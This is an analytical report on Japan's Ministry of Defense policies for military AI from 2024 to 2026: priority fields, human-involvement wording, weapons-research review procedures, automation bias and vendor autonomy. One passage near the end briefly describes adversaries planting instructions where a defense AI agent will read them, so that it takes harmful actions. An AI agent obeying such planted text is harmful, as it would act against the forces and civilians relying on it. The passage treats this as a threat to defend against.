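# Japan's Ministry of Defense policy on military AI

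## The July 2024 basic policy: why the ministry wants AI and where it would use it

Japan's Ministry of Defense runs the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), the country's armed forces, which have ground, maritime and air services. The name reflects the postwar constitution, under which Japan keeps forces only for its own defense. The ministry's Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), founded in 2015, develops and buys the SDF's equipment. Sharma (2024), in *Japan’s AI defence policy*, credits ATLA with a central role in funding military AI in a country whose universities and companies had long avoided military work.

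On 2 July 2024 the ministry published its first policy on AI, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針*, or Basic Policy on Promoting the Utilization of AI. Some official English texts call it the "MOD Artificial Intelligence Strategy". Tomida Haruka, a ministry official writing in her own name, notes in RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025) that the United States, Britain and France had issued such policies several years earlier.

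Two legal terms come up throughout the ministry's writing on AI. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage, and to take precautions that keep civilian harm low. The ministry's slides on AI in weapons research, *責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン* (2025), also list the ban on causing excessive injury or unnecessary suffering. Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on an exact definition.

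In December 2022, the cabinet adopted a National Security Strategy, a National Defense Strategy and a Defense Buildup Program. The last two called for AI in unmanned systems, in command and intelligence work, and in tools that help commanders decide. But the ministry still had no common approach for its separate projects. It hoped that publishing a policy in 2024 would provide one, help the services share data and staff, and let companies, voters and foreign partners know what to expect.

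### Two reasons for turning to AI

Japan's Ministry of Defense takes both of its reasons for wanting AI from the National Defense Strategy. The first is that warfare is changing, and Japan's future defense depends on whether the SDF can cope with new ways of fighting. The ministry points to American work on a command system that would merge data from many sources, and to China's effort to build up unmanned forces with AI. The second is that Japan's population is shrinking and ageing, so the SDF must use its people more efficiently. The ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara* (2024) records Minoru Kihara, then defense minister, giving the same two reasons when he announced the policy.

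The number of people aged 18 to 26, a key recruiting group, fell from 17.43 million in 1994 to about 10.2 million in 2024 and is projected to fall to about 7.16 million by 2044, according to *The personnel base of the Japan Self-Defense Forces* (Sato, 2025). In March 2025 the SDF had filled 89.1 percent of its posts (220,252 of 247,154), but 60.7 percent in the lower enlisted ranks. Better pay has begun to help recruitment, but Sato doubts that such measures can offset the demographic trend. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat calls keeping the SDF at its current size "unrealistic" in the mid to long term.

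Both reasons apply to drones. Chinese unmanned aircraft now routinely fly around the East China Sea and Taiwan, and Japan's Air Self-Defense Force sends up crewed fighters in response, which takes far more people and money than China needs to fly the drones. Sato therefore recommends replacing some crewed aircraft with unmanned ones.

It is less clear how far AI in general would relieve the shortage. Vacancy rates are highest in the junior enlisted ranks, while much of the work the ministry would use AI for is analysis and staff work. The 2024 Basic Policy does not estimate how many posts or hours AI would save.

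### What counts as AI, and which tasks suit it

The ministry notes that AI has no settled definition and can include programs that only follow rules written by people. In the 2024 Basic Policy, it uses the term to mean machine learning, software that finds rules for itself in large amounts of data, including generative AI. It chose this narrower meaning because machine learning can handle more complex work than hand-written rules can, but also brings problems that older software did not have, such as bias from lopsided training data. As a result, the policy's precautions about data and bias have little bearing on weapons that run on fixed rules alone, even highly automated ones.

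Japan's Ministry of Defense sorts what AI can do into five functions: classification, anomaly detection, regression (predicting a quantity, such as sales from the season and the weather), natural language processing, and choosing actions through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which behavior yields the most reward in the long run.

All of this depends on data, so the output becomes unreliable in situations without precedent. Accuracy also drops when the data in actual use differ from the training data, a problem that engineers call domain shift. Nor, in the ministry's view in 2024, could AI take in everything going on around people and work out what the problem was. People have to do that first, and the ministry warns against using AI for its own sake. It derives four conditions for a suitable task:

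1. People have identified the problem.
2. A correct answer exists, or at least something that looks like one.
3. One of the five functions can solve the problem.
4. The ministry can obtain training data of sufficient quality and quantity. (Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, since the program's own trial and error produces the data.)

Recognizing ships in satellite pictures easily passes this test. Whether a picture shows a destroyer has a definite answer, and daily surveillance keeps producing more pictures. Choosing what to do in a battle fits much less well, because nobody can look up the correct answer and the SDF has no combat experience to draw on. The ministry concedes part of this, writing that data on large-scale operations are hard to collect in the real world and suggesting simulations as a future source. It still makes command and control one of its priority fields,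 without explaining how that field meets the second condition.

### The seven priority fields

The seven fields are target detection and identification, intelligence gathering and analysis, command and control, logistics, unmanned systems, cyber security, and paperwork. According to Tomida's RSIS commentary, work was already under way in all seven. The ministry also wants its people to try AI in other fields where it might solve a problem.

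Target detection and identification means finding objects in sensor data and establishing what they are. SDF personnel have done this by hand, but the volume of radar tracks, satellite images and aerial photographs is growing beyond what they can handle. AI would take over much of the sorting, partly through edge computing, which processes data near where it is collected instead of in a distant data center. The ministry expects better and faster identification. It acknowledges that AI makes some errors but sets no accuracy standard for this field. If the software labels a civilian vessel a warship, everyone who later relies on that label starts with the wrong information.

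In command and control, AI would help turn surveillance results into possible courses of action and present them to the commander in time. Japan's Ministry of Defense also mentions more advanced targeting in this area. Its example is a cross-domain operation in which a network links ground, naval and air equipment spread over a wide area that includes space. One AI tool classifies images and sounds to improve detection. Another drafts options for the commander, who still makes the choice. The aim is speed, but a commander in a hurry has little time to question a ready-made option. The ministry repeats a civilian warning about automation bias, meaning excessive trust in automated systems, but adds no safeguard of its own for commanders in combat.

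The ministry's plans for AI go furthest in unmanned systems. AI would control the craft and make decisions about its behavior, so that it could operate more autonomously and work alongside crewed equipment. The ministry does not specify which decisions, and its description of the field does not distinguish steering around a rock from opening fire. Some of the research was well advanced. The ministry's slides include a project on AI aboard unmanned aircraft that began in fiscal 2022 and another, from fiscal 2024, on an unmanned surface vessel for combat support.

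The remaining four fields are intelligence, logistics, cyber security and paperwork. For intelligence, AI would collect and assess material from the internet and social media, along with radio signals and images. In logistics, it would use supply and breakdown records to forecast demand for spare parts and repairs, and would draw up transport plans. In cyber security, AI would spot suspicious behavior on networks, and the ministry would also defend its own models and datasets against attack. The ministry hopes that automating paperwork will free people for work that needs judgment or an understanding of what others want.

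### Human involvement

In one sentence that applies to all seven fields, the 2024 Basic Policy states that AI supports human judgment and that those who use it should bear in mind the need to ensure human involvement.

The ministry took the idea from two civilian documents. The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which a government innovation council adopted in March 2019, call for AI to assist people as an advanced tool and for people to decide for themselves how to use it. The AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries issued in April 2024, are for everyone who uses AI in their operations, including public bodies. They advise users to consider bringing in human judgment instead of leaving a decision to AI alone.

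That advice appears under the heading of fairness and is meant to prevent unfair output, which suits a bank screening loan applications. Japan's Ministry of Defense strengthened it from something to consider into something to ensure, but did not work out what involvement means when the output is a target. The policy does not specify who must be involved, when, with what information, or with what power to stop the system. A loose reading would count a person who sets a drone's mission in the morning and never looks at it again as involved. Tomida, in her RSIS commentary, describes the approach as "human-in-the-loop", a term that usually means a person must approve each action. Sharma expected a human presence in every chain of command. Both readings are stricter than the ministry's wording.

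The ministry holds that the principles of international humanitarian law apply to every weapon, whatever its technology. It says it will not develop or introduce equipment whose use would violate international or domestic law. It also repeats Japan's statement that the country does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement.

The ministry did not adopt the business guidelines in full. It argues that they are meant for all kinds of organizations, so they do not necessarily match developments in defense, and that applying every provision to the SDF would be inappropriate. It also points out that the guidelines themselves allow for public bodies needing a different approach from private firms. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since advice on filter bubbles, for instance, has little relevance to operating a submarine. But the ministry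 does not name the provisions it considers unsuitable. It quotes those it considers important, on safety, security, record-keeping and other matters, and treats the guidelines as one reference among several. The guidelines are voluntary even for businesses, so they do not bind the SDF.

### Data, staff and bureaucracy

Tomida writes of "severe shortages" of both data and talent. The ministry acknowledges that it had not begun to build the data infrastructure that AI training requires until fiscal 2023, and that each service had its own information systems. It wants all personnel to regard data as a strategic asset. It plans to catalog existing data, agree on common formats and move the services' main systems into a shared cloud. Staff would then repeatedly analyze new data from operations, retrain the model and send the improved version back to the units. The director of the ministry's buildup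 planning bureau acts in effect as chief data officer.

These steps are sensible but slow, because each system moves to the cloud only when it is due for replacement. Even with a perfect catalog, the SDF would have far less data of its own than civilian developers have. To address this, the ministry proposes holding exercises to collect data and researching models that learn from small samples.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning* (Hinata-Yamaguchi, 2026) describes two further obstacles. Japan may not have enough data centers or the electricity to run them, and it may not be able to protect them. As the SDF relies more on AI, it has more to defend. The ministry addresses attacks on data and models, but its 2024 Basic Policy contains no plan for the power supply.

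The ministry wants to have data specialists, AI engineers and project leaders on staff. It also wants ordinary users to understand the basics of AI, for example that a chatbot can invent facts. It offers courses at several levels. It accepts that uniformed personnel cannot do everything, and has hired outside advisers since fiscal 2020 and civilian analysts since fiscal 2021. The ministry's review sheet for the program, *ＡＩ導入推進に関する経費* (2025), lists 230 course participants in fiscal 2022, 322 in 2023 and 382 in 2024. The share whose knowledge or skills improved was 83.4 percent in 2022, 61.4 percent in 2023 and 75.8 percent in 2024, against a target of 80 percent. In fiscal 2024 about a third of the program's budget went unspent. The ministry spent ¥83 million, less than ¥3 million of it on courses and the rest on advice and information.

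The policy is meant to ease a shortage of people, but it depends on people who are also in short supply. Outside experts reviewed the program in public on 20 June 2025, and Japan's Ministry of Defense published the minutes. The budget for advice and training that year was ¥118 million. One expert likened it to a private company's training budget. Another compared it with the ministry's total AI spending, which she put at ¥90.6 billion for fiscal 2023, ¥85.0 billion for 2024 and ¥54.7 billion for 2025. Several could not see the overall plan or what the ministry considered the bottlenecks, and they asked for evidence of labor saved. The official in charge replied that the ministry was still choosing its measures of success by trial and error.

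Bureaucracy may be the hardest obstacle. Sharma wrote that the policy's success would depend partly on whether officials could handle the regulatory and security questions, and partly on how fast the military adopted civilian technology, which large companies hesitated to supply for fear of harming their image. Nineteen months later, Hinata-Yamaguchi called Japan's progress "modest and incremental". The new AI offices were small, many projects were at an early stage, and a cautious civil service resisted changes in procedure. The 2024 Basic Policy addresses this resistance with a committee that spreads good practice between departments and a warning that the ministry could become inefficient and outdated, but it sets no deadlines for officials.

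### The promise of a guideline for weapons research

Japan's Ministry of Defense committed to writing more exact rules only for weapons research. It wanted developers to borrow civilian methods, such as running small trials before full development, involving the eventual users early, and continuing to test a system after it enters service. It also repeated the business guidelines' advice that AI developers should control the quality of data, test for unexpected conditions, limit the damage if a connected robot goes out of control, and document their work so that outsiders can check it.

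The basic policy did not explain how engineers should honor Japan's international statements, including the US-led Political Declaration on military AI, which Japan endorsed in 2023. The ministry therefore promised a separate guideline for putting those commitments into practice in research and development, with the aim of AI that is reliable, robust and under human control. It published the guideline in June 2025.

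## The June 2025 guideline: how research on AI weapons is reviewed

Defense Minister Gen Nakatani announced the promised guideline on 6 June 2025. The Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025) records two aims: to manage risk across all the ministry's research and development, and to let companies know in advance what the ministry would expect of them, which should bring more AI into military equipment.

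Version 1 of the *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* bears the Ministry of Defense's name and is on ATLA's website. The English text is a provisional translation, so the Japanese text prevails in case of doubt. The two differ in a few places that affect how strict the rules are.

### Whom the guideline binds and what it covers

The people who plan and run projects to develop AI equipment "should comply" with the guideline. It is ministry policy, not law, and contains no penalties. The ministry also lets each project adapt the process, because development work takes many forms. The guideline applies to companies through the projects they join. For instance, reviewers check that someone on the development team, which includes contractors, is accountable for explaining the system.

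Like the 2024 Basic Policy, the guideline covers only machine learning, so it does not apply to a weapon that runs entirely on hand-written rules. It applies from the first concept to the end of development, and mainly to projects that build a prototype.

These limits matter because the SDF does not develop everything it uses. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, Japan's Ministry of Defense plans to use existing foreign technology to field early a system that would help select targets for the SDF's joint operations. It also plans to buy attack drones. A finished foreign product involves no Japanese prototype, so the reviews probably would not apply to it, even if its software helps choose what to attack. The ministry's general promise not to introduce unlawful equipment would still apply, but without these reviews to support it.

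### Sorting systems by their effect on weapons

The ministry first determines whether the AI's output affects a function that can destroy something. If it does not, the system is low-risk. If it does, the project's concept goes to a legal and policy review, and the ministry cancels the project if it fails. Only projects that pass are classified as high-risk AI-equipped systems, and they then go to a technical review.

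The risk classification can depend on where a system is taken to end. Suppose AI aboard a reconnaissance drone labels a ship as a warship, and a separate missile unit fires because of that label. In the English text, the destructive function can lie anywhere in the system "in which the equipment is included", which could mean the whole network of drone and launcher. The Japanese text has only "within the system", which a project office could take to mean the drone alone. Under that reading the software would be low-risk, even though a wrong label could lead the missile unit to kill a fishing crew. The ministry does not specify who makes the classification.

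For low-risk systems, the project office mostly does the assessment itself. It goes through the ministry's list of technical questions at progress meetings and other suitable times, much as it handled risk before the guideline. These systems need neither of the two reviews, so the classification largely determines whether anyone outside the project has to examine the AI.

### The legal and policy review

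This review takes place before the project begins, when there is only a concept to examine. The project office explains the planned functions and expected use to a committee that makes overall decisions on AI equipment. The reviewers must include legal experts and the offices responsible for legal matters. The Ministry of Defense's slides, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), label the committee as internal and both the committee and the project office as government.

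The committee applies Requirement A, which has two parts. A-1 concerns the law. In substance, the reviewers ask:

- Does the concept include measures against superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering?
- Can the weapon distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only the military ones?
- Are there measures to prevent attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage?
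- Can the SDF take precautions at every stage, from choosing a target to carrying out the attack?
- Does the concept fit the rest of international humanitarian law, other international law and Japanese law?

None of these questions is specific to AI. The ministry included them because compliance with international humanitarian law is central to the international debate on new weapons. The standard is slightly weaker in the English translation than in the Japanese. In English, the project must not be "non-compliant", which suggests that reviewers have to find a breach. The Japanese wording excludes any project for which compliance cannot be ensured, so serious doubt could be enough to stop it.

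A-2, which reflects Japanese policy, requires that the system not be an "autonomous weapon with lethal force that operates completely without human involvement". Reviewers check whether the weapon allows an appropriate level of human judgment and would operate within a responsible chain of human command. The ministry does not define an appropriate level, so the committee has wide discretion over weapons that give people some role. The ministry says it may revise A-2 if international talks produce new ideas that Japan wants to adopt.

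A review of a concept can't establish whether the software will work. An office can plan to distinguish army trucks from civilian ones long before anyone knows whether the software can do it. The ministry leaves that question to the technical review.

### The technical review

Here the review panel examines whether the prototype has the functions it needs to keep meeting Requirement A in real use. The panel meets at four milestones or similar points: before the project starts, before the ministry approves the design, before testing and before operation. Its members are ministry staff with specialist knowledge of AI. They consult outside experts "as necessary", and the ministry's slides show these private-sector experts advising the panel but not sitting on it.

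The panel goes through the seven parts of Requirement B. For each part, the table gives one question and an example of a tool, from the guideline's appendix, that could help a project answer questions in that part.

| Part | Subject | One question for the reviewers | Example of a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-1 | Human responsibility | Can the operator step in at the right time and to the right degree? | None |
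| B-2 | Operator's understanding | Can the operator get the system improved after noticing a malfunction? | Drift detection |
| B-3 | Fairness | Does bias in the model stay within an acceptable level? | What-If Tool, which compares performance across subsets of data |
| B-4 | Verifiability and transparency | Can someone later check the methods, data and algorithms? | Model cards, which document how a model works |
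| B-5 | Reliability and validity | Do the tests use several different measures? | EQUI(NE2), which estimates how uncertain each prediction is |
| B-6 | Safety | Does a safety mechanism reduce the risk of malfunction or a serious accident? | PyOD, which finds abnormal values in data |
| B-7 | Legal compliance | Are there measures to keep operation within the law and internal regulations? | None |

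B-1 requires a weapon's designers to define what the AI does, what the operator does and what the operator is responsible for. B-2 requires them to build in measures against excessive reliance on the AI, a safeguard missing from the 2024 Basic Policy.

The ministry sets no numerical thresholds for these criteria, so the panel has to decide, project by project, what counts as acceptable bias or reliability. There are good reasons not to set one error rate for every machine, since a mistake by a mine detector and a mistake by a gun have different consequences. The ministry is also less definite about what happens when a project fails this review than when it fails the legal review. The guideline has no rule that a project must stop if it fails Requirement B, though a panel could presumably hold up the design or the tests.

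The last listed milestone comes before operation. The ministry plans for staff to retrain models on new data from operations, which can make a model behave differently from the one the panel examined. The guideline does not require a new review after retraining. The ministry recommends that SDF units try out prototypes, report problems and take over risk management once the developers have verified the system well enough for the units to maintain it. The Japanese appendix quotes a stricter version of one of the B-5 questions that also covers the effects of retraining during operation, but the ministry left those words out of the list that reviewers use.

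### The American toolkit in the appendix

The guideline's appendix lists 14 tools from the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) produces. The tools are reference material, and projects need not use them.

Drift detection, for example, guards against domain shift. The software library Alibi Detect compares incoming data with the training data and can raise an alarm when the two diverge, as when a model trained on summer roads is used in snow. The ministry suggests it for the B-2 question about improving a system after a malfunction. After an alarm, somebody still has to decide whether to stop the machine, and somebody has to collect new data and retrain the model.

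The ministry's other suggestions include a nine-question survey of how much operators trust a system, with statements such as "I understand the system's limitations." For B-5, the ministry points to nine American measures of a model's quality, including accuracy, speed, resistance to deliberate attack and how well the training data represent real operations. It also recommends consulting experts who know how earlier AI projects failed.

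The appendix has no tool for B-1 or B-7, the parts closest to human control and the law. That is understandable, because no software library can determine whether an operator has enough time to make a real decision. Some of the fairness tools were also built for other settings. FairML, for example, looks for links between a model's predictions and attributes such as sex and race. A target recognition system may instead be biased by training pictures that show military trucks in the open and civilian trucks in towns.

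CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* describes more than 70 tools, mostly open-source, and states that listing them is not an endorsement. US Defense Department staff still need the normal approval before installing one. CDAO calls the process voluntary, and its introduction to the toolkit describes it as a means of self-evaluation. A project that uses these tools will have better evidence to show a review panel, but the panel still has to judge that evidence.

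The American program behind the toolkit has also had problems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 that CDAO faced problems with staffing and collaboration in its responsible AI work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* also describes a January 2026 strategy that prioritizes speed and calls for AI models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Japan can keep using the open-source tools whatever happens to the American program, but it would be unwise to count on CDAO to keep them up to date.

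### An illustration: one vehicle in three designs

Japan's Ministry of Defense has not published a worked example, so the one below is invented, but it is based on a real research project on unmanned ground vehicles that runs from fiscal 2025 to 2027. The ministry shows such vehicles carrying supplies and patients, keeping watch and destroying enemy unmanned vehicles. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes the development of a small general-purpose model.

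Suppose first that the vehicle only carries supplies and uses machine learning to help it recognize the road and steer around obstacles. It has no weapon, so the AI cannot affect a destructive function, and the system counts as low-risk. The project office would ask itself whether an operator can halt the vehicle and whether the tests include night and snow. A heavy vehicle that fails to notice a pedestrian can kill, but nobody else has to check the office's answers because the ministry's classification depends on weapons, not on danger in general.

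Suppose the office now adds a missile to the vehicle. The software searches for enemy vehicles and marks them on a screen, and an operator decides on every shot. Because the marks influence what the missile hits, the project needs a legal and policy review before it starts. The committee would want to know how the system tells an army truck from a farmer's truck, what prevents a shot when civilians are nearby, and whether the operator can call off an attack. If the answers satisfy the committee, the vehicle becomes a high-risk AI-equipped system.

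The technical panel would then review the armed vehicle throughout development. Before approving the design, it might examine how long the operator has to look at each target. A design that allowed two seconds would keep a person in the process but could still fail B-1, which requires appropriate timing of human control. Before the tests, the panel might compare the test data with the terrain where the SDF expects to fight. Before operation, it could check the test results and whether operators had begun to approve targets marked by the software without checking them.

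In the last design, the vehicle drives into an area, picks out vehicles with soldiers inside and fires, with no person taking part at any point. This fails A-2, and the ministry would cancel the project before anyone built a prototype. Better software would not change this, because even a vehicle that made fewer mistakes than a human gunner would still be a lethal weapon without human involvement.

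Harder cases lie between the armed vehicle with an operator and the one without. An officer might approve an area and a type of target, then leave the vehicle to choose each target. The committee would have to decide whether that is an appropriate level of human judgment, and the guideline contains no test for this. A-2 concerns lethal force, so it is also unclear how it applies to a weapon that attacks only unmanned vehicles.

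### Who checks the ministry?

The Japan Times called objectivity a key challenge because ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects. The guideline partly addresses this. Once a project goes to review, the project office does not judge its own weapon, legal specialists take part in the decision to start, and the technical panel can call in outside experts. But the reviewers work for an organization that wants more AI in its equipment, and they decide when they need an outside opinion. Secrecy is a plausible reason to keep the panels internal, though the ministry does not give it.

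Another model available to the ministry was ATLA's external evaluation committee, an organizationally independent body governed by rules dating from 2015. The committee hears from scholars and other outside experts on technical aspects of research projects, and ministry rules require a report on its findings. It is meant to improve projects, not authorize them, so it could not simply take over the AI reviews. But it shows that regular outside scrutiny of defense research is possible in Japan.

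Outsiders also know little about how the reviews work in practice. The ministry wrote that it would set out the detailed procedures and institutional arrangements separately, and that it would update the guideline. Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no such rules, no second version and no published review results. The rules may well exist inside the ministry, but the public cannot tell how many projects the committee has examined, whether it has canceled any, or how often the technical panel has listened to an outside expert.

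The Japan Times also pointed out that the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much of their AI data companies disclose, and some of that data involves intellectual property. Under B-4, a project must make its data, methods and algorithms clear enough for someone to verify later, but the guideline does not specify what happens if a contractor refuses. The ministry could demand access in its contracts, and telling companies this before they bid would fit the aim of predictability. The appendix suggests a milder option in data cards and model cards, short documents that describe a dataset or a model without handing it over. These would protect trade secrets, but a reviewer who sees only the card has to trust the company about much of its content.

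For projects already under way in June 2025, Japan's Ministry of Defense promised only to consider a response case by case, based on the guideline's intent and how far the work had progressed. This is practical, since a review designed for concepts makes less sense once a prototype is half built. As a result, the full procedure does not automatically apply to some of the ministry's most prominent AI research, such as the project on AI aboard unmanned aircraft, which runs to fiscal 2027, and the one on the combat support vessel, which runs to fiscal 2030.

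## The November 2026 Defense AI Vision and the drone purchases planned with it

On 27 November 2026, Japan's Ministry of Defense published the Defense AI Vision, a revision of its 2024 Basic Policy. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針* (2026), the ministry keeps the earlier policy's ideas on human involvement, data and staff, but wants to move from separate uses of AI to changing how Japan exerts its defense power.

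In *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, the journalist Kojima (2026) finds the 2024 policy somewhat restrained by comparison. He quotes Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi telling reporters on the day of publication that the aim was to turn AI and data into power to protect the country, and to connect the SDF's capabilities so that they work as one force.

### Why the ministry revised the policy after two years

The technology had changed since 2024, when the ministry mostly had in mind software that solves one defined problem, such as recognizing a ship. The Vision adds AI agents, which connect to several systems and carry out a series of tasks within a set authority, and "physical AI", which helps machines such as robots perceive and act. Agents are harder to control than image classifiers. An officer can accept or reject a classifier's label, but an agent arranging a resupply might check fuel stocks, book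 a ship and change a repair schedule before anyone looks at the result.

The war between Iran and the US-Israeli side gave the ministry another reason to use AI. Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* describes an analysis the ministry released on 4 September 2026. The ministry found that American forces were using AI to select targets and means of attack, which sped up their decisions and made their operations far more efficient. Iran was responding by using large numbers of drones and closing the Strait of Hormuz. The ministry concluded that the SDF must keep pace with American decision-making.

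The force working at that speed is Japan's ally, the United States, rather than an enemy. If the two countries' staffs fight together, a Japanese officer who takes ten minutes to check a target may hold up an American who takes one. The lesson is also incomplete, because a force can choose targets faster without choosing better ones, and Jiji's summary of the analysis gives no figures on mistaken targets.

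The shortage of people has also become more pressing. In October Koizumi said the SDF would lose about 40,000 people by 2035 and 90,000 by 2045, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The 2045 figure is about two-fifths of the SDF's strength in March 2025.

The government is rewriting the three national security documents of December 2022, from which the ministry took its original reasons for using AI. Koizumi told parliament in October that he would revise the AI policy in light of that work, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (2026). But the AI policy came out before the documents were finished. On 4 December the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), citing Japanese media, reported that the government aimed to finish them on 18 December.

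Jiji Press' *Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026) says the government's security documents will stress "denial capabilities", meaning forces that could deter an invasion by threatening heavy losses, and will address warfare with AI and drones. A second Jiji report, *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System* (2026), adds that the government was considering Japanese-made AI for the SDF's command and control system, which would be the first use of AI in that system.

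### Three shifts and five principles

The ministry describes its goals as three shifts. Information should lead quickly to decisions and action. People should command and bear responsibility. And the ministry should choose its own AI and keep improving it. Five principles govern how it intends to do this:

1. Humans hold judgment and responsibility.
2. Use is responsible and follows law and rules, including international humanitarian law, from research through to operation.
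3. AI is safe, reliable and transparent, and someone can account for it.
4. The ministry secures the ability to use the technology and data it needs, continuously and autonomously.
5. Adoption starts from the mission, happens quickly and leads to further improvement.

The second principle repeats Japan's statement that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons.

The third and fifth principles are in tension because thorough testing takes time. The ministry does not rank them, so a project manager with a deadline can cite the principles to justify either hurrying or waiting.

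The Vision lists seven fields of use, as in 2024, but the fields are slightly different. Target detection is no longer a separate field, and sorting radar tracks and satellite images now falls under intelligence analysis. A new field covers training and international activities, such as multilingual coordination on peacekeeping missions. The ministry says it wants one unbroken flow from information to a human decision, and then to the movement of units and their supplies, rather than simply AI in more places.

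Connecting image analysis, command software and drones makes the 2025 Guideline's risk classification harder to apply, because a great deal of software that looks ordinary can then affect the firing of a weapon.

### The change in the wording on human control

In its 2024 Basic Policy, the ministry wrote that people who use AI should bear in mind the need to ensure human involvement. The Vision states that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), a Kyodo News report in The Straits Times, describes this wording as stronger on human oversight.

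The Vision is clearly stronger than the old wording in one respect. Its first principle specifies what the people involved must do, which the old wording left open. They make the decisions, set the AI's purpose and the limits of its authority, keep track of what it is doing, supervise it, and intervene if necessary. The ministry has to provide the means for all this. An officer who sets a drone's mission and never looks at it again would not meet this standard.

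But the ministry also describes the second shift as a move away from operations in which people only check AI output. It wants people to define the AI's purpose and authority, supervise it according to its use and risk, and be able to step in when needed. The word "only" makes the description ambiguous. People might still check each output and take on these other tasks as well, or supervision might replace many of those checks.

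The second reading seems more likely for agents, since a person who had to approve all twenty steps of a task would save little time. Specialists use the term "human-on-the-loop" when AI acts while a person watches and can stop it. This is looser than the "human-in-the-loop" approval that Tomida read into the 2024 policy. So the Vision raises the minimum that the ministry asks of people, but also makes it easier to justify no longer having a person approve each action.

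One operator might supervise twenty armed drones guarding a strait. In one design, each drone needs the operator's approval before it fires. In another, each drone alerts the operator to its target and fires after ten seconds unless the operator objects. In both designs, a person set the mission, supervises it and can intervene. But if a drone mistakes a ferry for a landing craft while the operator is busy with another drone, the operator may miss the alert, and people on the ferry could die under the second design because the drone would fire without approval.

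The Vision offers some protection against the second design because it requires supervision to match the risk, and a lethal attack is among the riskiest uses of AI. In command and control, the ministry says AI should narrow down information and options so that commanders can decide sooner, while people make the final judgment about an opponent's intentions. It says it is not aiming for a system in which AI decides. But Nihon Jiji Shimbun points out that the ministry has left open which missions will have human supervision and intervention, and at what stage. The requirement to match supervision to risk therefore doesn't yet settle whether a person must approve each attack.

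"Responsibility" restricts weapons less than it may appear to, because it determines who must answer for an attack afterwards, not whether that person had the time and information to prevent it. The problem is most serious when an enemy jams the radio link. The ministry plans to look for fallback methods that would let missions continue when communications fail or AI is unavailable. This is sensible for a supply drone, but a supervisor who has lost contact with an armed drone can neither watch nor stop it, so the fallback would have to include a rule on whether the drone may still attack.

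### Automation bias and testing after deployment

The ministry now promises education and training for both users and supervisors to counter automation bias. Both groups should compare AI proposals with other information and their own expertise rather than accept them uncritically. Commanders should also be able to see, as far as possible, a proposal's assumptions, underlying information, degree of certainty and limits.

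This is an improvement, but comparing takes time, and the ministry wants AI to save time. A staff officer with half an hour to review three proposed strikes can call the unit that took the photographs, but one with thirty to review will probably look at the certainty score and move on. Training alone cannot fix that. Someone also has to limit how many proposals an officer receives, or require a minimum review time for those that involve an attack.

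The third principle fills a gap in the 2025 Guideline, which does not require a new review after the ministry retrains a model. The ministry now accepts that an AI system's performance can change after it enters service. It calls for tests before the system enters service, monitoring in operation, regular re-evaluation, checks at each update and, where necessary, a return to the previous version. It also wants to be able to trace the data and processing that influenced a decision, as far as is technically possible and reasonable.

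The method is straightforward for software at a headquarters. If an update makes a ship classifier worse at recognizing fishing boats, monitoring should reveal the drop, and technicians can restore the old version. The method is much less suited to a cheap drone that destroys itself in its attack. Nobody can examine the drone afterward, and unless it transmitted its data first, the evidence of why it chose its target is lost. The ministry would have to monitor the model across the whole fleet and pay for data links on drones whose main advantage is their low price.

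The ministry also expects attacks on the AI itself. Opponents might tamper with data or plant misleading information where an AI system will read it, so the Vision treats models, training data and connected outside services as one thing to defend. This is especially important for an agent with authority over several systems, because a planted instruction could lead it to take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers.

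### Vendors, the chief AI officer and the missing plan

Kojima considers the fourth principle, on the ministry's own autonomy, the most notable. The ministry wants to be able to decide for itself when to update, improve, stop or replace an AI system, even one that a company supplies. Before signing a contract, officials should check that they can move data and specifications elsewhere when it ends. They should compare total costs, not just the purchase price, and include the cost of people who check and correct the output.

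The ministry says autonomy does not require making everything in Japan. It will weigh performance, safety and reliable supply rather than nationality, and it wants Japanese and American AI systems to work together. Kojima takes this to mean that the ministry assumes it will use American companies' models but wants to keep the power to switch or stop them. He thinks keeping that power will be difficult because those companies are so strong. Dependence on a supplier also affects human control. If only the supplier can change how a targeting tool behaves, an officer who notices a fault can do little except turn the tool off.

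The ministry's chief digital officer will take charge of all this and will also become chief AI officer and chief data officer. An organization under that official will manage data for the whole ministry. Combining the jobs should reduce disputes between the services over data. However, the ministry will set out the organization and its powers separately, so it is not yet clear whether the chief AI officer can stop a project that one of the services wants.

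The implementation plan, also still to come, will name who carries out each priority project and who is responsible for it, and will set a schedule, resources, measures of success and review dates. The Vision contains no budget or deadlines, but it says the ministry should judge success by changes in real missions, not by how many AI systems it has installed. The measures it mentions include the quality and speed of decisions, the safety of personnel and total cost. Speed is by far the easiest of these to measure, since it is rarely possible to establish after a battle what the best decision would have been.

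### SHIELD and the budget

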